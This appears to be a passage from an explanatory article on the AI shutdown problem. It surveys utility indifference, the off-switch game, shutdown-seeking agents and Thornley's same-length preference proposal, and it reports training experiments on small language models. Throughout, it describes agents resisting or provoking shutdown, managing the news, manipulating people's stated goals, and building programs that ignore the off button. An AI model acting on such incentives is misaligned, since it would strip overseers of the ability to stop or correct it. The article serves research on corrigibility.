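- make no effort to cause a press
- build other agents or programs only if those obey the button too
- pursue its normal goal in every other respect

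### Why a fixed value doesn't work

The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. A normal utility function applies if the button is not pressed, and a shutdown utility function applies if it is. Either function could use any scale on its own, but once the designer combines them, their relative levels affect what the agent does.

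Suppose carrying on is worth 100 and shutdown is worth s. At a cost of k, the agent can lower the chance of a press by δ. It gains δ·(100 − s) by doing so, and it interferes if

100 − s > k/δ

The rule that set the size of a penalty for death, gain divided by risk, also applies here. Suppose an outcome without shutdown is worth 100. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent will give up as much as 50 units of utility to lower the chance of a press by 0.5. If shutdown is worth 98, it will give up at most 1. If shutdown is worth 102, it will give up as much as 1 to raise the chance of a press by 0.5. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to prevent the press if the value of shutdown is too low, and to cause it if the value is too high. In their version, the agent loses the utility it gives up only if nobody presses the button, so an even smaller gap between the two values is enough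 to create an incentive.

They think setting the value of shutdown too high could be very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might do harm on purpose to make the programmers press it.

For an agent to stay indifferent to shutdown, the value of shutdown has to change with the agent's prospects. If carrying on and shutdown are both worth 100, the agent is indifferent at first. But if it then wins a lottery, carrying on becomes worth more than 100 and the agent has a reason to avoid the shutdown button. If its prospects get worse instead, it has a reason to seek the button.

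### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed a way to set the value of shutdown so that an AI does not care about it. He imagined an AI with explosives attached and a person ready to detonate them. If the AI valued the explosion exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to interfere with the detonator. Working out that value by hand would require understanding everything the AI values, so Armstrong's method calculates it from the AI's own utility function.

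In the three-step model, let N(a) be the normal utility the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button. Let S(a) be the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. The designer adds a correction, θ(a), to the utility after a press and chooses it so that the two cases are equal:

N(a) = S(a) + θ(a), which gives θ(a) = N(a) − S(a)

If the chance of a press is p, the expected utility of the action is

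(1 − p)·N(a) + p·(S(a) + θ(a)) = N(a)

The probability of a button press no longer affects the agent's expected utility, so the agent won't give up any utility to change it. The agent still shuts down after a press, because by then θ(a) adds the same amount to the value of everything it could do next, so it picks the action with the highest shutdown utility.

For example, if carrying on is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 5, the correction θ is 95. If the agent wins a prize worth 50, carrying on is worth 150 and θ rises to 145. The baseline B always equals the value of carrying on, so it is no longer a fixed number. An agent that acts many times needs a separate correction for every history it might reach.

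The correction can still leave the agent with a reason to avoid states where someone can press the shutdown button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version that gives the agent the utility it could still expect once it has reached such a state. That may be less than it would have received by staying away.

### How exact the correction must be

Suppose θ is too low by an amount e. The expected utility of an action is then N(a) − p·e, so the agent gains δ·e by lowering the chance of a press by δ. If it must lose k in utility to do this, it will interfere when e is greater than k/δ. If θ is too high by the same amount, the agent will give up k to make a press more likely.

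| Cost of interfering, k | Change in the chance of a press, δ | Largest error that leaves the button alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0011 |

If carrying on is worth 100, the third row allows an error of at most one part in 5,000. A more capable agent can probably influence people with less effort, so the correction would have to become more accurate as the agent improved.

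The error that matters is the gap between θ and what the agent itself expects. An agent that calculates θ from its own estimates has no gap, even if those estimates are wrong. A gap appears if θ comes from the designer, a separate model or imperfect training. Armstrong also points out that the formula divides zero by zero if the agent learns that one of the two outcomes is impossible. He suggests using an event such as a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't change or work out in advance.

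### What exact indifference leaves out

Even a perfect correction doesn't meet all five requirements. Soares and colleagues prove that until someone presses the shutdown button, the agent acts exactly like one that has the normal utility function and is sure nobody will press the button. It therefore won't give up anything to prepare for a shutdown.

In the paper's example, an agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It can write a program that ignores the shutdown button, or one that brings the machines to a safe stop when the button is pressed but costs slightly more to write. The table adds illustrative numbers.

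| Program | Carrying on | Shutdown before correction | Correction θ | Shutdown after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Obeys the button | 99.9 | 5 | 94.9 | 99.9 |

The agent chooses the program that ignores the button. The shutdown utility function gives a very low score to machines that keep running, but θ fully offsets it. A larger penalty would not change the agent's choice, because θ would rise by the same amount.

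The agent can also gain by choosing when a press happens. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the only case without a press is heads, which is worth 10. The correction makes the press worth 10 too, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". Conversely, the agent would remove a mechanism that pressed the button after good news, such as heads.

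The note *Indifference utility functions* later defines the correction in a way that avoids the problem with the coin. This definition assumes that pressing the button has a small chance of not working, and gives the agent the utility that the agent would expect if someone pressed the button and nothing happened. After tails this utility is 0, so building the arm leaves the agent's expected utility at 5. But the new formula still cancels the shutdown utility, so the agent would still pick the program that ignores the button.

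*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which utility indifference works. The person in charge must stay vigilant and keep the ability to shut everything down, including any agents the first one has built. The agent must also lose nothing by being cautious. The building site case does not meet these conditions. A forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, argues that the problem is more general and presents a proof that no agent can robustly combine indifference to shutdown with sensible preferences between bets that leave the chance of shutdown unchanged.

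### The off-switch game

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown learns nothing when a person presses its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats a press as evidence of what the person wants. The robot in the paper tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a utility of 0, which is a harmless choice as long as the robot and the person use the same utility scale.

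Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

If the robot waits, a person who knows the true value will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

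Suppose the robot values being off at w, while the person still decides as before. Deferring is then worth 6 + 0.4w, and acting without asking is worth 2.8. If w is below −8, the robot acts without asking, because it would rather do the harm than be off. If w is above 10, it switches itself off immediately. It defers for any w between −8 and 10, so the designer has far more room for error than with utility indifference.

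This room comes entirely from the person's knowledge. Suppose the person flips a coin to decide whether to switch the robot off. Deferring is then worth 1.4 + 0.5w, the average of the values of acting and being off, so it can't be worth more than both. The robot is willing to defer only if w is exactly 2.8, the value of acting, which makes it indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that treating the person as a random event in this way gives results like those of Soares and colleagues.

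Real people fall between these cases. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring in the original example is worth 6 − 9.2ε, so the robot defers as long as ε is below about 35%. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the advantage of deferring as

σ² × (how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

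The response here is the average increase in the chance of approval per unit of utility. The person's judgement is more useful to an agent that is uncertain, and a more confident agent expects to lose more utility each time the person overrules it. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

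A robot that is certain what a person wants will defer only if the person never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds similarly that when the person has limited rationality, the robot must be uncertain to keep its off switch. But a designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but did less for the person, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from.

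### When a robot has reason not to ask

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the result depends on assumptions that real agents may not meet. In one example, a robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first raises this only to 40.5, because it avoids a 10% chance of booking a hotel she dislikes, at an average loss of 5.

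The advantage of asking is so small that even a small chance of a wrong answer removes it. Alice might mishear the question, lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

Rob still wouldn't object to hearing Alice's answer if he could then ignore it. With ε at 2%, he would book regardless of her answer. Information can't make an ordinary expected utility maximiser worse off on average, but deferring also requires Rob to obey.

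Neth gives another reason Rob might not ask, which is that some agents avoid information even when it is free. An agent may prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case or isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is often too hard for any real computer. The objection shows that there is no guarantee an agent will ask without further assumptions, but it doesn't show how often such agents would refuse.

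A robot with good reason to think a person is mistaken arguably shouldn't defer, as with the toddler, and Neth accepts that Rob may be acting rationally. But Rob's confidence depends on his prior beliefs, and a strange prior can make him confidently wrong. The game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If they have to specify a correct prior over those preferences instead, they have much the same problem.

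An agent that learns what people want may have a reason to influence what they tell it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that such an agent could manipulate people into changing its goals in ways that make high utility easier to reach.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives deference lexical priority instead of relying on uncertainty. The agent has five utilities, for deferring to people, keeping the switch available, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain in the task can make up for a loss in deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where it can't observe everything. The proof applies to a real agent only if the designer defines each utility well enough.

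### Agents that want to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (*Shutdown-seeking AI*, 2024) propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. People would put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them in return for useful work. For example, they might keep the shutdown button in a safe and open the safe once the agent has finished its tasks. The self-terminating universal agent also had a motive to seek shutdown, because all its rewards were negative.

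Goldstein and Robinson see three advantages in giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down. First, shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing, and a designer can reward it directly in training. Second, the goal gives the agent less reason to keep acquiring resources. An agent that wants to make a thousand paperclips may go on making and counting them forever, because it can never be completely sure it has succeeded. An agent that wants to shut down knows it hasn't succeeded while it is still thinking, and once it succeeds it can't continue. Third, the goal works as a tripwire. If the agent becomes able to overcome the obstacles to shutdown, it shuts itself down.

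Soares and colleagues rejected this approach because such an agent might misbehave to make people switch it off. Whether it does depends on how quickly and reliably each route leads to shutdown. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step. Finishing a task leads to shutdown in 50 steps, so it is worth 60.5. Misbehaving takes 5 steps, works 70% of the time and otherwise gets the agent nothing. The agent misbehaves because that route is worth 66.6.

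Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can change the agent's surroundings so that it gains less from misbehaving. They suggest a slow shutdown, in which people cut the agent's computing power until it is still on but can do almost nothing. If this delayed full shutdown by 100 steps, misbehaving would be worth only 24.4. They also argue that failures would be safe, because people could shut the agent down, learn from the mistake and try again.

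This reply works for Goldstein and Robinson's example of an agent that produces disturbing pictures instead of cute ones. It is less convincing if the misbehaviour causes irreversible harm. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using these agents only during development and deploying agents with other goals afterwards. That would protect users from manipulation, but the deployed agents would have no tripwire.

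Training might also instil a slightly different goal, such as pressing the button instead of shutting down, or shutting down as many times as possible. An agent that regarded its copies as part of itself might try to destroy them too. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge these risks but think training an agent to seek shutdown would still be considerably easier than giving it the exact balance that utility indifference requires. A shutdown-seeking agent might resist attempts to remove its goal, so people could stop it but not necessarily correct it.

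### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley (2024) proves three theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* about why indifference is hard to achieve. Agents that meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value. More patient agents will give up more. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 per step and 0 for shutting down values carrying on forever at 10 if its discount factor γ is 0.9, but at 100 if γ is 0.99.

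One of the conditions is the completeness axiom, which says that an agent with no preference between two options must be exactly indifferent between them. An agent that is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one will prefer the long one as soon as it gets slightly better. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes agents with incomplete preferences. They prefer some lives to others of the same length, but they have no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are. He calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the agent's whole life up to shutdown.

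He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

No single utility function can represent these preferences. Let X be a short life, Y a long one, and Y⁺ a long one that is better than Y. The agent has no preference between X and Y, or between X and Y⁺, so X would need the same utility as both. But it prefers Y⁺ to Y, so Y⁺ must have a higher utility than Y. Thornley compares the agent to someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

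An agent that chooses at random between short and long lives might also resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent outside training never gets to choose the length of its life with certainty, because every option leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. He assumes that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities, just as someone with no preference between two flavours won't bribe the shop to rig a draw between them. It follows that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lives of different lengths, a property he calls neutrality.

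His example is an agent that wants only paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or give up a paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Chance of a short life | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares only lives of the same length. Whether its life is short or long, it makes one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting, so it allows shutdown.

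If one option is better for a short life and the other is better for a long one, neutrality doesn't determine the choice. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule. For each possible length, the agent takes the option's expected utility given that length, and adds these up without weighting them by probability. In his example, an agent can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Earning now scores 1 for a short life and 1 for a long one, for a total of 2. Investing scores 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

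The agent does need an exchange rate for improvements, which sets how much an extra dollar in a short life counts against one in a long life. Thornley would set this rate in training. But the agent does not need a common zero, because adding an offset c to every step adds c·T to each life of length T under both options. The two totals change by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. Changing the baseline has no effect for the same reason.

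### What a neutral agent still gets wrong

A neutral agent acts as if it can't affect when it will shut down, so it can be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 by legal work or steal $2, and will earn another $100 later if it is still running. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, while working makes it only 1% likely. On average, working yields $100 and stealing yields $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing gives it an extra dollar whether it shuts down early or late. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. This assumes that they notice the theft and can tolerate the damage.

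An agent that is reckless about shutdown doesn't have to be reckless about accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot wrecked by a car hasn't shut down. Its life continues at a utility of 0 per step until the signal arrives. In his example, crossing a busy road gives a robot an even chance of earning 4 or 0, while waiting for a gap in the traffic earns 3 for certain. Both lives end at the same step, so the robot compares an expected utility of 2 for crossing with 3 for waiting, and it waits.

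Neutral agents can also manage the news. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can arrange in advance for a later shutdown to become more likely if things go well. This raises the expected utility of the longer life from 2.5 to 3.33 and leaves the shorter one unchanged, so the agent makes the arrangement if it gives up nothing by doing so. Thornley thinks the problem is unlikely to be serious, because the agent would have to bind itself beforehand and would usually have to give something up to do that. Managing the news also conflicts with the independence axiom, so the proposal gives up a second of the four axioms of expected utility.

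The argument for neutrality applies only if resisting shutdown requires the agent to give up something it values. Thornley expects that it nearly always will, because resistance uses time and energy that could go towards the agent's goals. One exception is accidental resistance, as when an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its own shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He recommends having several separate ways to shut the agent down.

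### Training and experiments

Ordinary training doesn't teach an agent to choose at random, because a deterministic policy is always among the best in a Markov decision process. Thornley's method gives an agent less reward when a run is the same length as an earlier one, and hides the earlier lengths from the agent. He and his co-authors call this reward "discounted reward for same-length trajectories" (DReST).

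Suppose an agent does two runs, each either short or long, and repeating a length halves the reward for the second run. If a good run earns 1, an agent that always picks the long run gets 1.5. One that picks at random, with equal odds for each length, averages 1.75. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't remember which length it picked first, so choosing at random is the best it can do. The reward still depends on how well the agent performs in each run, so it has a reason to pursue its goal.

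In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested the method on simple agents in small grid worlds. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths of time before shutdown, and usefulness by how well it pursued its goal given each length. The agents learned to be neutral and useful.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to agents with deep neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains, the agents in the grid worlds could lengthen a game by moving onto a button. Usefulness was scored relative to the length of the game, so a short game played well could score as highly as a long one. The deep-learning agents were 11% or 18% more useful than agents with a conventional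 reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The language models reached nearly the highest possible usefulness.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also tested the language models on a kind of choice that had not come up in training, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. This is the closest test so far of whether random choice leads to neutrality.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
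|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

After training, the models almost never favoured accepting a loss to change when they would be shut down, but on average Qwen still accepted one 30% of the time and Llama 23%. Thornley's theory requires a probability of zero, because a neutral agent always turns down such a trade. Training that rewards random choice may also have made the models less decisive in general, which would lower the figures in the second row of the table without teaching the models anything about losses.
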